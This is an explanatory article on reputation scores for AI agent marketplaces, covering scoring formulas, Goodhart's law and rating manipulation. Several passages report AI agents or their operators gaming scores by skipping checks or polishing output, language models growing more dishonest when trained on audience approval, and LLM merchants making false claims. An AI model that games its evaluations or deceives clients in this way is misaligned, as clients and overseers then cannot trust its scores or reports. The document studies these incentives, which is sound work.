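# Reputation scores for AI agents: what they measure, how they gate access and what behaviour they reward

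## What is a reputation mechanism, and how does it act as feedback?

A reputation mechanism collects reports on how participants in a market have behaved, turns the reports into a score, and publishes the score to help others choose whom to deal with. Examples include the ratings of eBay sellers and Uber drivers. Since 2025, developers have been building such mechanisms for AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks for others with some independence and are usually based on a large language model.

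Clients can rarely tell in advance how good an agent is, and they can rarely watch it work. A reputation score gives them evidence about an agent they have never used. It also gives whoever runs the agent a reason to keep the work good, because an agent with a bad score gets less work in future. The score therefore influences the behaviour it measures, and much of what goes wrong in reputation mechanisms results from this feedback.

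### Once round the loop

In a hypothetical online marketplace, businesses hire agents to process supplier invoices. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, then either approves payment or flags a problem, such as a duplicate or a wrong amount. A client with thousands of invoices a month cannot check every one, so it checks a small sample.

Three agents offer the service. Agent A has a long record and catches most errors. Agent B runs on an equally good model, but the company behind it can save money by having it skip the delivery notes, and clients rarely notice. Agent C is new, and no client knows how good it is.

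The company behind B is its operator. An operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and can change its model, instructions, tools or memory. A rater reports on an agent's work and may be a client, another agent or an automated judge. A consumer reads the scores to choose an agent and may be a person, a platform or another agent. The same business is often a consumer before a job and a rater after it.

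Suppose a client sends B a batch of 500 invoices, and B doesn't check them against the delivery notes. The client checks 20 invoices, finds that B approved payment for goods that never arrived, and leaves three stars out of five. The marketplace averages the last hundred reports, so if this report replaces an old five-star one, B's score falls from 4.60 to 4.58, a drop too small for anyone to notice. But if other clients find similar errors, the score keeps falling, new clients choose A instead, and B's operator has a reason to restore the check. The next batch then produces new reports, and the loop repeats.

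*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes the same loop, but between the score and the hiring decision it adds credibility (how believable the agent seems) and trust (the client's willingness to be vulnerable to it). These steps matter because clients do not all react to the same score in the same way. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history and trust as a private threshold that each client sets according to the task. A client might accept a score of 4.58 for stationery invoices but refuse it for a construction contract.

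The feedback usually reaches the operator, who can swap the model or rewrite the instructions. It can also reach the agent directly, if the score appears in the text the agent reads before it acts. In the experiments in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), language models played online merchants, and each merchant received its sales and its own rating of zero to five stars every round. The instructions linked sales to reputation but left out that false claims lower reputation, so a merchant could learn this only from the penalty.

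*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulates a gig market, called AI-Work, with language-model agents. In each round an agent either bids for jobs or sits out to train a skill. Nobody in the market, including the agent itself, can see the agent's true skill. The platform ranks bids by price and public reputation, and the quality of the finished job then updates the winner's reputation, which counts in later rankings.

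### Hidden quality and hidden effort

Economists distinguish between hidden quality, which is how good a seller is, and hidden effort, which is what the seller does when the buyer cannot see. Tadelis, in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms*, illustrates both with the home-rental site Airbnb, where a host may keep quiet about a known defect in the apartment or skimp on cleaning between guests. The textbook name for the first problem is adverse selection, because bad sellers can crowd out good ones when buyers cannot tell them apart. The second is called moral hazard.

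In the invoice market, C is a problem of hidden quality and B is a problem of hidden effort. For an AI agent, effort can mean computing time, and Chiu and colleagues mention saving it as one way that moral hazard could arise among AI agents. B saves computing time by leaving out the comparison.

A score can inform clients about which agents are good, and it can also discipline agents and operators by changing what they do when they risk losing future work. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as a form of capital because a good record attracts future business, which gives its holder something to lose.

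A score can do one of these jobs without the other. In the extreme case where buyers already know every seller's costs and abilities, a score adds no information about quality, and its only use is to get sellers to make an effort. *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard* analyses that case. Tadelis works through a small game in which the separation is less obvious.

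A buyer values a good at $25. The price is $15, shipping costs the seller $5, and the buyer pays first. An honest seller always ships and earns $10. An opportunistic seller can keep the $15 and send nothing, and will do so if the two trade only once. The buyer does not know which type the seller is. If the seller is honest with probability *p*, the purchase is worth the risk only if 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*) ≥ 0, which means *p* must be at least 0.6.

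Now suppose they trade in two successive months, *p* is above 0.6, and the buyer stops buying after being cheated. If the seller cheats in the first month, he earns $15 in total. Shipping in the first month earns him $10 and keeps the buyer, whom he can then cheat for $15 in the second. If a dollar next month is worth δ dollars today, shipping first earns at least as much when 10 + 15δ ≥ 15, or δ ≥ 1/3, which is true for most sellers.

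Because the record makes every seller behave well in the first month, the buyer can't use it to tell honest sellers from opportunistic ones. Both enter the second month with identical histories, and the opportunistic seller then takes the money. B's spotless score may likewise belong to an agent whose operator is careful only while the score is worth protecting.

The opposite failure is easier to picture. If C simply cannot read handwritten invoices, a low score warns clients away and does nothing for C's reading, at least until the operator finds a better model. Nor does a score have much hold on an operator who plans to leave. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, recount earlier evidence that eBay sellers collect more negative ratings just before they quit than over their lifetime on average. (Hu and colleagues go much further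 and argue that language-model agents cannot ground a reputation at all.)

Reputation can also discipline agents only weakly. In AI-Work, the standard contract pays a flat fee, so poor work doesn't reduce an agent's pay for that job and hurts the agent only through its reputation. When Chiu and colleagues tied pay to the quality delivered, average client utility rose from 0.31 to 0.66 across the market designs they tried, so reputation alone had evidently left clients much worse off than they could have been. However, agents in AI-Work cannot slack on a job once they have won it. They choose whether to give up a round of income to train, so the result is more about investment in skill than B's kind of corner-cutting.

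### What eBay's 2008 rule change did

The best evidence on how much each job contributes comes from human sellers. Buyers and sellers on eBay could once leave each other negative ratings, and many buyers held back for fear of getting one in return. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that sellers in the electronics category answered a negative rating with one of their own 37 percent of the time. In May 2008, eBay barred sellers from rating buyers negatively.

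The share of negative ratings fell by half and disputes by 17 percent, even though complaining had become safer. Hui and colleagues separated the effect of changes in each seller's sales from the effect of changes in each seller's quality. They attribute between 49 and 77 percent of the improvement to poor sellers leaving or selling less, and the rest to better service.

Klein and colleagues studied the same change and interpreted it differently. They followed about 15,000 eBay users and tracked a separate set of anonymous star ratings, whose average rose from 4.71 to 4.76. Because eBay ratings are so close together, that rise is equivalent to moving from roughly the 40th to the 60th percentile of sellers. Sellers who had been below the median improved most. The exit rate did not rise, and Klein and colleagues concluded that the rule had worked mainly by making existing sellers behave better.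 The complaints they sampled are consistent with this, since most were about problems a seller can easily fix, such as poor communication.

Hui and colleagues object that Klein and colleagues sampled sellers a year before the change, so the sample was made up of survivors who were less likely to quit. They also argue that selection includes bad sellers who stay but sell less. The first objection seems right. The second is less decisive, because Klein and colleagues also looked for shrinking sales and found none. When Hui and colleagues applied their own method to that dataset, they still put selection at 48 to 58 percent, so the disagreement is partly about method. Their calculation is also rough, and it assumes that sellers would otherwise not have changed. Both teams find that sellers who stayed served buyers better, so the evidence for discipline is stronger than the evidence for any exact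 split between discipline and selection.

Neither split necessarily applies to AI agents. It is easy to tell whether a human seller has improved or left, but an operator can replace the model inside B overnight and keep the name, which makes the two hard to distinguish.

### Identity checks, certificates and deposits

People sometimes confuse reputation with other devices that help strangers deal with one another, such as proof of identity. Proof of identity establishes that the agent requesting access is B and has permission to open the client's accounts. Yu and Singh (2000), in *A Social Mechanism of Reputation Management in Electronic Communities*, point out that passwords and digital certificates establish only this. They don't show whether the agent will use its access well.

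In certification, somebody tests B before anyone uses it and vouches for the result. Benchmark scores work this way for language models, but Chiu and colleagues warn that the scores' link to real-world performance is often tenuous. A certificate also describes the agent only as it was on the day of the test, while a reputation is updated with new evidence.

A stake is a deposit that the operator loses if someone proves misconduct. It can protect C's first client, when C has no record. Guarantees can also partly substitute for reputation. *Reputation and Regulations* found that a buyer-protection programme on eBay lowered the premium that sellers earned from a reputation badge.

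In practice, designers combine these devices. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites Hu and Rong's classification of six bases for trust between agents, including reputation, proof, stake and constraint.

### From merchant courts to agent registries

Reputation mechanisms are much older than the internet. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how medieval merchants could trust people they seldom met. Reputation keeps a trader honest if other traders know how he has behaved, but in a large community it is impractical for everyone to keep track of everyone else. In their account, private judges kept the records for the merchants. Their main example was the Champagne fairs, the hub of European trade for much of the thirteenth century.

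Edwards and Ogilvie re-examined the Champagne fairs in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012) and found that public institutions had enforced the contracts there. The fairs therefore do not demonstrate that reputation can support trade without a public authority. The model still shows that a central record can make reputation easier to use.

eBay introduced its feedback system in February 1996, a few months after its first auction. Originally any user could rate any other, whether or not they had ever traded. From February 2000 every new rating had to refer to a transaction. The headline score that Tadelis describes is simple arithmetic, positive ratings minus negative ones, with the percentage of positive ratings beside it.

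Meanwhile, computer scientists were designing reputation systems for software agents. In Yu and Singh's system, personal assistant agents found services for their users and passed referrals to one another. Each agent kept its own ratings of the others and gave more weight to reports from agents it trusted. Agents lost trust faster than they gained it. Later models included the Beta Reputation System in 2002 and FIRE and TRAVOS in 2006. Hu and colleagues observe that all this work assumed that agents would keep the same identity and behave fairly consistently.

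Gatta and colleagues date the start of markets for AI agents to May 2025, with the launch of x402, a protocol that lets software pay for data and services online. ERC-8004, a public standard for registering agents and recording feedback on them, was proposed in August 2025. ERC-8183, which holds a client's payment until an evaluator rules on the work, was proposed in February 2026. Job sites for agents, such as ClawGig and ClawTasks, appeared in early 2026. Chiu and colleagues describe them as a more fragile form of gig platform, with cheap entry, little verification and rudimentary reputation systems.

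*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and colleagues, 2026), whose own proposal is for software engineering agents, argues that the inherited mechanisms fit such markets badly. Agents can optimise against clients' evaluations, skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another, and checks range from a quick automated test to an expensive expert review. In the invoice market, B's operator could tune it to do well on the sort of invoice that clients tend to sample, and A's good record on domestic bills might predict little about its handling of customs paperwork. A five-star rating would look the same whether it came from an accountant or from a script that checks only the formatting.

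## What should the score measure?

With a five-star rating, each client decides what deserves five stars. One client takes off two stars because a batch arrived late, another because a payment was wrong, and the average mixes the two complaints. A marketplace can instead publish a declared utility, a list of the outcomes that count in the score and how much each is worth.

*On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (Cristianini and Scantamburlo, 2019) discusses a similar proposal for society at large. The publisher Tim O'Reilly argued in 2013 that the kind of feedback Uber collects from passengers could work better than government regulation. His scheme needed clear outcomes, real-time measurements of them, and rules that change in response. Ratings supply measurements, but someone still has to choose which outcomes to measure.

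### Putting prices on outcomes

Suppose that C, the newcomer in the invoice market, has by now done enough work to have a record. The marketplace declares that a correctly processed invoice is worth $10, that each minute of processing costs $0.10, and that a privacy breach, such as sending a supplier's bank details to the wrong company, costs $600. If each job is one invoice, the score is the average value per job:

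score = 10 × (share correct) − 0.10 × (minutes) − 600 × (breaches per job)

| Agent | Correct | Minutes | Breaches per 1,000 jobs | Value without breach term | Value with breach term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 10 | 0 | $8.80 | $8.80 |
| B | 95% | 2 | 1 | $9.30 | $8.70 |
| C | 90% | 1 | 0 | $8.90 | $8.90 |

One breach in 1,000 jobs costs B an average of 60 cents a job, which takes it from first place to last. The ranking changed because the designer added a term to the score, not because any agent behaved differently.

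The ranking also depends on the prices. B stays first if a breach costs less than $400 and comes last if it costs more than $500. C beats A only because time is priced so high, and at 8 cents a minute A would come first. Mistakes also cost oddly little in this formula, since an agent that gets an invoice wrong only fails to earn the $10. If each wrong invoice also cost the client more than $1.25 to correct, A would come first. A designer who cannot justify the exact prices should at least check which rankings depend on them.

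Somebody must also be able to observe each outcome. Minutes come from a log, but checking correctness requires comparing the work with the delivery note, which clients do for only a small sample. Breaches are even harder to measure because they are rare. An agent with B's breach rate has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 jobs without one, so C's clean record means little unless it is long.

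Designers of scores for AI agents have mostly used abstract weights instead of dollar values. *Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scores each finished task on quality and timeliness. Quality runs from 0 to 1, timeliness is one minus the fraction of the allowed time that the agent used, and the two weights add up to one. If quality has a weight of 0.7 and timeliness 0.3, for example, an agent that finishes in half the allowed time gains 0.15 over one that uses all of it, which is enough to offset a fall in quality from 0.90 to 0.69. Few clients would accept this trade for their invoices, but it is hard to spot in the weights and would be obvious in dollars.

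### Whose losses count, and which losses have no price

The supplier whose bank details leak is not B's client and leaves no rating. If $400 of the $600 loss falls on the supplier and the marketplace counts only what clients lose, B's score rises to 9.1 and B is first again. The platform also has its own interests, and may value speed more than its clients do if it earns a commission on every invoice.

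Cristianini and Scantamburlo warn that a system of this kind can pursue its own utility, and they caution against assuming that this matches the collective utility. The published formulas support their warning. Qi and colleagues count quality and delay. *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026), a scheme for agents that work together on a project, counts success, quality, the fit between the agent's skills and the task, and the result of a verification check, and subtracts for lateness. Neither formula has a term for harm to outsiders, so such harm affects the score only if the checks on the task happen to cover it.

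An agent can offset even a well-chosen penalty for harm by doing better elsewhere. If B raised its accuracy to 98 percent, its score would be 9.0 and it would lead the market while leaking as many bank details as before. Such offsetting is reasonable for lateness, but for harms where it is not, a designer can set a hard limit that an agent must meet however well it does on everything else.

A mild version cancels the credit for any job in which the agent breaks a rule. *HarmonyGuard* (2025) gives the formula for one such measure, completion under policy, which scores a task 1 if the agent finishes it and complies with the security policy, and 0 otherwise. When *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) tested three open web agents, they completed 24.3 percent of tasks on average but only 15.0 percent without a violation, so they broke at least one policy in roughly 38 percent of the tasks they completed.

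Cancelling the credit is far too weak a penalty for rare and serious harm, however. B would lose the value of one invoice in every 1,000, or about a cent per job, compared with 60 cents under the declared price.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose twelve metrics of reliability, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, but leave safety out of the overall score. To calculate the safety score, they multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtract the result from one. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a major one 1.0. B would get 0.999. Averaging that with the other scores would probably raise B's overall score, which is why they constrain any deterioration in safety separately.

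Zero tolerance is also flawed because it excludes any agent with a breach on its record, and an agent that works long enough will eventually have an accident. The rule therefore favours newcomers over veterans with a lower breach rate. A limit on the breach rate is fairer, but the marketplace needs enough jobs from each agent to estimate it. A designer could also set different limits for breaches of different severity, or exclude an agent only if its operator had ignored a known fault.

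### One score or several

An overall score makes agents easy to rank, but it can hide information a client needs. Chishti and Oyinloye illustrate this with two agents competing to check a smart contract, in this case a program that controls $10 million. Agent α has done 500 debugging tasks with a 92 percent success rate, and ten security tasks that only automated scanners have checked. Agent β has done 50 debugging tasks at 88 percent and 30 security audits at 85 percent, and experts reviewed all of its work on the audits. An overall score would probably rank α higher, since it has done more work and has a higher success rate.

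Their design, AgentReputation, keeps a separate "reputation card" for each type of work. Within a card, recent and rigorously checked jobs count for more. For the smart contract, the system uses only the security cards and ranks β above α. It can turn α away or require a larger deposit, and it can offer α smaller security jobs to build a record.

The principle is sound, but Chishti and Oyinloye have not tested the design, and their own example shows how imprecise a score based on few jobs can be. An agent that succeeds in 85 percent of thirty audits could have a true success rate anywhere from about 68 to 94 percent. Dividing the audits further, into smart contracts and web applications for instance, leaves fewer jobs on each card. Somebody also has to define the categories and rank the kinds of check, and Chishti and Oyinloye acknowledge that no standard exists for either.

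Other designs combine an agent's general reputation with a measure of how well it suits the task. Qi and colleagues give each agent one reputation score and a separate weight for each skill, which changes only after tasks that use that skill. They add the two when a job comes up, so a good general reputation can still make up for a weak skill. Kumal and colleagues limit this problem by multiplying reputation by the agent's fit with the task, so a good reputation counts for little on work the agent is not suited to.

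A marketplace can also divide a score by quality of work. C gets 90 percent of invoices right, but how much checking a client has to do depends on which ones C gets wrong. If C fails on every handwritten invoice and no others, the client can send those elsewhere, but if the errors are random, the client has to check every invoice.

Rabanser and colleagues use a consistency metric that distinguishes these cases. They run each task several times, find the success rate *p* on that task, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. Of two agents with 90% accuracy, one that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth scores 1, while one that succeeds nine times in ten on every task scores about 0.64.

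Accuracy is also a poor guide to reliability. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They used only two benchmarks, and reliability improved more on the more structured one, so how far it lags behind accuracy may depend on the type of task.

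Publishing the separate figures lets each client apply its own prices. A client that values a minute at 5 cents instead of 10 would value A at 9.3, C at 8.95 and B at 8.8. An automatic rule for assigning work still needs a single number, but it can calculate that number from the client's own prices.

### Work that nobody measures

Some of what clients value will be missing from a marketplace's published figures, however many it publishes. An agent might notice that a supplier's prices have crept up over several months and warn the client. The invoice formula doesn't reward this, and the time it takes lowers the agent's score.

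Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why stronger rewards can make such a problem worse. In one example, a homeowner who hires a contractor to renovate a house can easily tell whether the job finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the contractor will work a certain number of hours without extra reward, that he does not mind how he divides those hours among tasks, and that the job is worthless if he neglects the details entirely.

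If the homeowner offers a bonus for speed, the contractor loses some of it for every hour he spends on details, so he spends no time on them. With a flat fee, he has no reason to favour either task and will divide his hours as the homeowner asks. The best bonus is therefore zero, even though speed is valuable and easy to measure.

In less extreme cases, some reward is worthwhile. The best rate of reward for measured work rises and falls with

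*B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂

where *B*₁ is the value of a little more measured work, *B*₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and *k* is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. If an extra hour of matching invoices displaces half an hour of watching suppliers, and watching suppliers is worth twice as much per hour, the expression is zero and the marketplace should not reward matching at all. Noise in the measurement lowers the best rate further if the worker dislikes risk.

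The flat fee works only because the contractor works some hours diligently without an incentive. An operator pays for its agent's computing time, so it may not be willing to do the same. Without a score, B's operator might choose the cheapest processing it can get away with.

Two other remedies that Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss seem better suited to AI agents. An employer can restrict what workers do instead of rewarding them. The marketplace could likewise reject any approval unless the log records that the agent opened the delivery note. An employer can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. One agent could match invoices under a demanding score, and another could watch suppliers for a flat fee.

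Some evidence suggests that reputation can discourage some kinds of bad service by language models while encouraging another. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), models played experts selling treatments to customers who could not judge what they needed. With reputation in place, experts overcharged less and provided too little treatment less often, but those instructed to value overall efficiency provided too much treatment more often. Reputation may do less to discourage overtreatment because it still solves the customer's problem.

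### Goodhart's law

Economists use the name Goodhart's law for the general worry that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people start aiming at it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

They prove that the outcome depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, particularly on how common extreme gaps are. Suppose a client picks the agent with the highest score out of thousands. If every score is only slightly wrong, the top agent is probably very good. If a few agents have found a trick that inflates their scores enormously, those agents will top the list, however good the others are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds that choosing by score remains useful when extreme differences in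 true quality are more common than extreme errors.

An invoice agent can never be more than 100 percent accurate, so its true value is limited. But a score that counts positive ratings has no upper limit, so an operator who learns to fake ratings can raise it indefinitely. Capping the score would at least limit how far fake ratings can lift an agent above others.

The early proofs assumed that the error in an agent's score is independent of its true quality. That is unlikely in a marketplace, where poor agents have more reason to cheat. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*. They found that dropping it does not change the type of outcome when extreme values of both quality and error are rare. They also give an example where extreme errors are common and optimising the measure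 too far still does damage.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used two small language models, Qwen and Llama, each with about eight billion parameters, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated audiences chose between pairs of texts, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. They then used a separate model to check the texts for false or harmful content.

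Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. Under one training method, the share of Qwen's social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, and its win rate against the untrained model rose to 57.5 percent. Llama's disinformation on the same task fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent, although its posts also became more popular. In sales, Llama's rate of misrepresentation rose by only 0.3 percentage points, to 2.6 percent. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training, but its sales barely increased.

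The experiment concerns training, which changes a model far more directly than a reputation does. It still shows that selecting for what an audience likes can increase dishonesty when the measure doesn't penalise it. El and Zou also found that the models became more dishonest even when instructed to stay truthful.

### When a score can draw out real work

People can raise a score by gaming it or by getting better at what it measures. A student who studies for an exam, for example, improves the mark and learns something. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when a score can get people to study rather than cheat, and the same condition applies to AI agents.

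An operator might have ten units of effort to divide between real work, such as checking delivery notes, and polishing the visible output with tidy tables and confident explanations. Suppose the marketplace scores only how good the output looks, so that a unit of polishing earns two points and a unit of real work earns one. The operator would then get 20 points for putting all its effort into polishing and 10 for putting it all into real work.

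Raising the reward does not help, because it raises both totals in proportion. Half a unit of polishing always replaces a unit of real work. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this rate of replacement substitutability, and define it as the least effort, spent in any way, that produces readings at least as good on every measure as one unit of the desired work. Some rule that rewards better readings can draw out the desired work if substitutability equals one, its maximum, but no such rule can if it is below one, as it is here.

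The marketplace therefore needs another measure. Suppose it also checks, three months later, which payments passed an audit. A unit of real work earns one point on the audit and polishing earns none. If audit points count double, a unit of real work is now worth three points and a unit of polishing is still worth two, so the operator scores highest by putting all ten units into real work.

An added measure can help even if agents can fake it. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a student can cheat on the test or copy the homework, and a unit of effort spent on either trick earns three points on that piece of work alone. A unit of effort spent studying earns two points on each. If the test and the homework count equally, studying therefore earns four points in total, while either trick earns three. A designer should look for measures that good work improves together but that an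 agent has to fake separately.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that whenever any rule of this kind can draw out the desired work, a simple weighted sum can too. But the result assumes that the designer knows how much each kind of effort moves each measure. Operators will find tricks the designer has not thought of, and a new model can suddenly make an old trick take much less effort.

A badly chosen measure can also discourage useful behaviour. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite a concern that families may avoid asking for help if child welfare risk scores count their use of food stamps or public housing. Similarly, if the invoice market counted every question to a client as a delay, agents would learn to guess instead of asking.

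### Publishing the rule or hiding it

The audit changes the operator's behaviour only if the operator knows that it counts towards the score. If the rule is hidden, as it was from the merchants in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, an agent has to lie and be penalised before it can learn the rule, and its customers are harmed in the meantime.

Publishing a rule also lets people object to it. Suppliers can point out that the formula leaves out leaks of their data, and outsiders can find errors. For example, Kumal and colleagues say their scheme will reward agents for using fewer tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. But the printed formula adds the number of tokens used to the reward, so it would reward agents for using more.

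Publishing which outcomes a score counts and how it weights them also makes scores comparable. A score of 90 means the same thing on two marketplaces only if both count the same outcomes with the same weights. Even within the ERC-8004 registry, raters use different scales.

One drawback of publishing a scoring rule is that operators learn exactly what to game. To measure this effect, Akyol, Langbort and Başar (2016), in *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning*, divide the designer's loss when users know the rule and respond to it by the loss when they do not know it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, make the most careful case for secrecy. In their model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer does not. If the worker knows how much each task counts, he concentrates on the easy one. If the employer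 hides the weights, a worker who dislikes risk spreads his effort over both tasks in case the neglected one turns out to matter. The worker bears more risk, but in some settings the employer still does better than with any published rule.

This argument assumes that the worker dislikes risk. A large operator with many products may care little about the risk in any one market, and would then go back to the easy task.

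A secret formula can also be discovered. *Strategic Classification* (2015) points out that outsiders can often learn a rule from the decisions it produces, though it allows that some classifiers may need secrecy to work well. People have pooled their own records to try to reconstruct the formula used by SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring company. AI agents would make this easier. If an operator can see the inputs and the exact score for each job, five suitably different jobs are enough to solve for the five weights in a formula like the one Kumal and colleagues use. If the operator sees only a noisy average, it needs many more jobs, which gives large operators an advantage over small ones.

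Hiding a rule can make the scorer's own decisions worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes a lender that expects applicants to improve their figures and raises its threshold to allow for this. Applicants who know the threshold do just enough to meet it. Those who have to guess may stop slightly short, and the lender then rejects people it would have accepted under an open rule, including some who would have repaid. Because so many applicants end up close to the threshold, small errors in their guesses can affect many of them.

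Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in errors the price of opacity. It can be negative, so secrecy sometimes helps, but in their experiments it was often large. In their loan data, secrecy disproportionately harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for rules that change over time. If people respond to an average of past rules because they cannot see the current one, the guaranteed limit on the decision-maker's mistakes is higher.

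Most marketplaces would probably do better to publish the outcomes and prices but keep the choice of test cases secret. Chishti and Oyinloye recommend generating new tests continually, because agents can learn to pass familiar ones without being competent. The invoice market could announce that it audits 2 percent of jobs in full and state what each error costs, without revealing which jobs it will pick. B's operator would then know that delivery notes count but couldn't tell when it was safe to skip them. After an audit, the marketplace can publish the list of jobs it checked so that operators can check whether the selection was random.

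## How are ratings turned into a score?

Suppose clients in the invoice market report only whether each batch of invoices was satisfactory. Agent C has 9 satisfactory batches out of 10, and agent A has 90 out of 100. A plain average gives both agents 0.90, although there is far more evidence about A. An agent whose only batch was satisfactory would score 1.00 and rank first.

### Counting successes and failures

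Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a rule that takes the amount of evidence into account. For an agent with *s* successes and *f* failures,

score = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

In effect, the rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. C gets 10/12, or 0.83, and A gets 91/102, or 0.89. The agent with one good batch gets 0.67, and an agent with no record gets 0.50.

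The rule is named after the beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible success rate is, given the record. The score is the curve's mean, and the curve's width shows how uncertain the score is. The standard deviation is about 0.10 for C and 0.03 for A. A cautious client could subtract two standard deviations from each score, lowering C's to 0.63 and A's to 0.83.

Adding the imaginary results is equivalent to assuming, before any evidence comes in, that every success rate is equally likely. This underrates newcomers if most agents are good. If the typical agent succeeds 95 percent of the time, the marketplace could instead start each record with 19 imaginary successes and one failure. C would then score 0.93 and A 0.91. C would overtake A because it has less evidence to move its score away from the starting 0.95. When records are short, the designer's starting assumption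 can affect scores more than the ratings do.

Jøsang and Ismail also let a client split a report, for example into 0.7 of a success and 0.3 of a failure. They let valuable jobs count for more, so an agent can't build a strong record on trivial work alone.

### Remembering and forgetting

The plain beta rule assumes that each agent has a fixed success rate, as ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out. That is a poor assumption for software. Suppose B has succeeded on 950 batches out of 1,000, and its operator then installs a cheaper model that succeeds only 70 percent of the time. After another 100 batches, B's score has only fallen from 0.95 to 0.93.

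A moving average responds faster:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest result

where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. One failure takes a perfect score down to 0.9, and the agent then needs seven successes in a row to get back above 0.95. If B's score starts at 0.95 and its success rate drops to 0.70, its score will on average be halfway to the new level after seven batches.

But the moving average also reacts to luck. If an agent's success rate stays at 90 percent, its score will typically vary by about 0.07 above or below 0.90. Putting a weight of 0.99 on the past reduces this to about 0.02, but B's score then takes 69 batches to fall halfway. Giving the past more weight preserves evidence of an agent's good record and protects it from a run of bad luck, but the score takes longer to reveal a decline.

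Jøsang and Ismail added forgetting to the beta rule by multiplying the old counts by a fixed factor before adding each new report. With a factor of 1, all reports keep full weight, and with a factor of 0, only the last report counts. A factor of 0.9 limits an agent's record to the equivalent of ten jobs, so even an agent that never fails can't score above 11/12, or 0.92. An agent reaches 0.91 after 30 flawless jobs. One with thousands of flawless jobs scores only slightly higher, so it has little more reputation to lose.

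Kumal and colleagues measured the trade-off in simulations of DART, which removes an agent if its recent work looks too abnormal. DART took about six rounds to detect a bad agent when it judged agents on their last three tasks, and 48 rounds when it used their last 20. Lowering the threshold for removal also sped up detection, but at the lowest setting DART wrongly removed 13 percent of agents.

A designer must also decide whether old results lose weight as time passes or as the agent completes new jobs. If they lose weight with new jobs, as in the formulas above, 22 easy jobs are enough to reduce a failure to a tenth of its original weight. An operator could therefore use low-value jobs to make a bad result count for less, unless valuable jobs carry more weight. If results lose weight with time, the operator only has to wait for the failure to matter less.

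### How false ratings move the score

All these calculations take the ratings at face value. Suppose instead that an agent has 20 honest ratings out of 100, ten of 75 and ten of 85, and that its operator wants to raise the average from 80 to 90. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, give formulas for how much cheating this takes. If the software accepts ratings of any size, one false rating is enough, and it must equal

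(*n* + 1) × target − *n* × current average

where *n* is the number of existing ratings. Here that is 21 × 90 − 20 × 80, or 290. If the software caps ratings at 100, the operator needs

*n* × (target − current average) / (100 − target)

perfect ratings, which is 20 × 10/10, or 20.

The software behind ERC-8004, the public registry for AI agents, accepts positive or negative ratings as large as 10³⁸. When Xiong and colleagues studied the registry's first months, the most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

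A cap would not have protected most agents, because they had so few ratings. Where ratings appeared to use a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needed only one more perfect rating to average 90.

The ERC-8004 specification leaves readers to choose which raters and which kinds of rating to include, using labels that the raters attach, and does not recommend averaging everything. But the labels don't guarantee a common scale. Under the label "review", some raters seem to have marked out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, one of the three blockchains in the study, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of those recorded revenue. Averaging these revenue figures with quality ratings rewards agents for their reported income.

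Other ways of averaging resist some attacks better than others. The table uses the same 20 honest ratings. The trimmed mean drops the highest tenth and the lowest tenth of ratings before averaging, with the number dropped from each end rounded down to a whole number.

| Rule | Score after one rating of 290 | Perfect ratings needed to reach 90 | Zeros needed to fall to 70 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
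| Mean, no cap | 90 | 20 | 3 |
| Mean, ratings capped at 100 | 81 | 20 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean, no cap | 80 | 19 | 5 |
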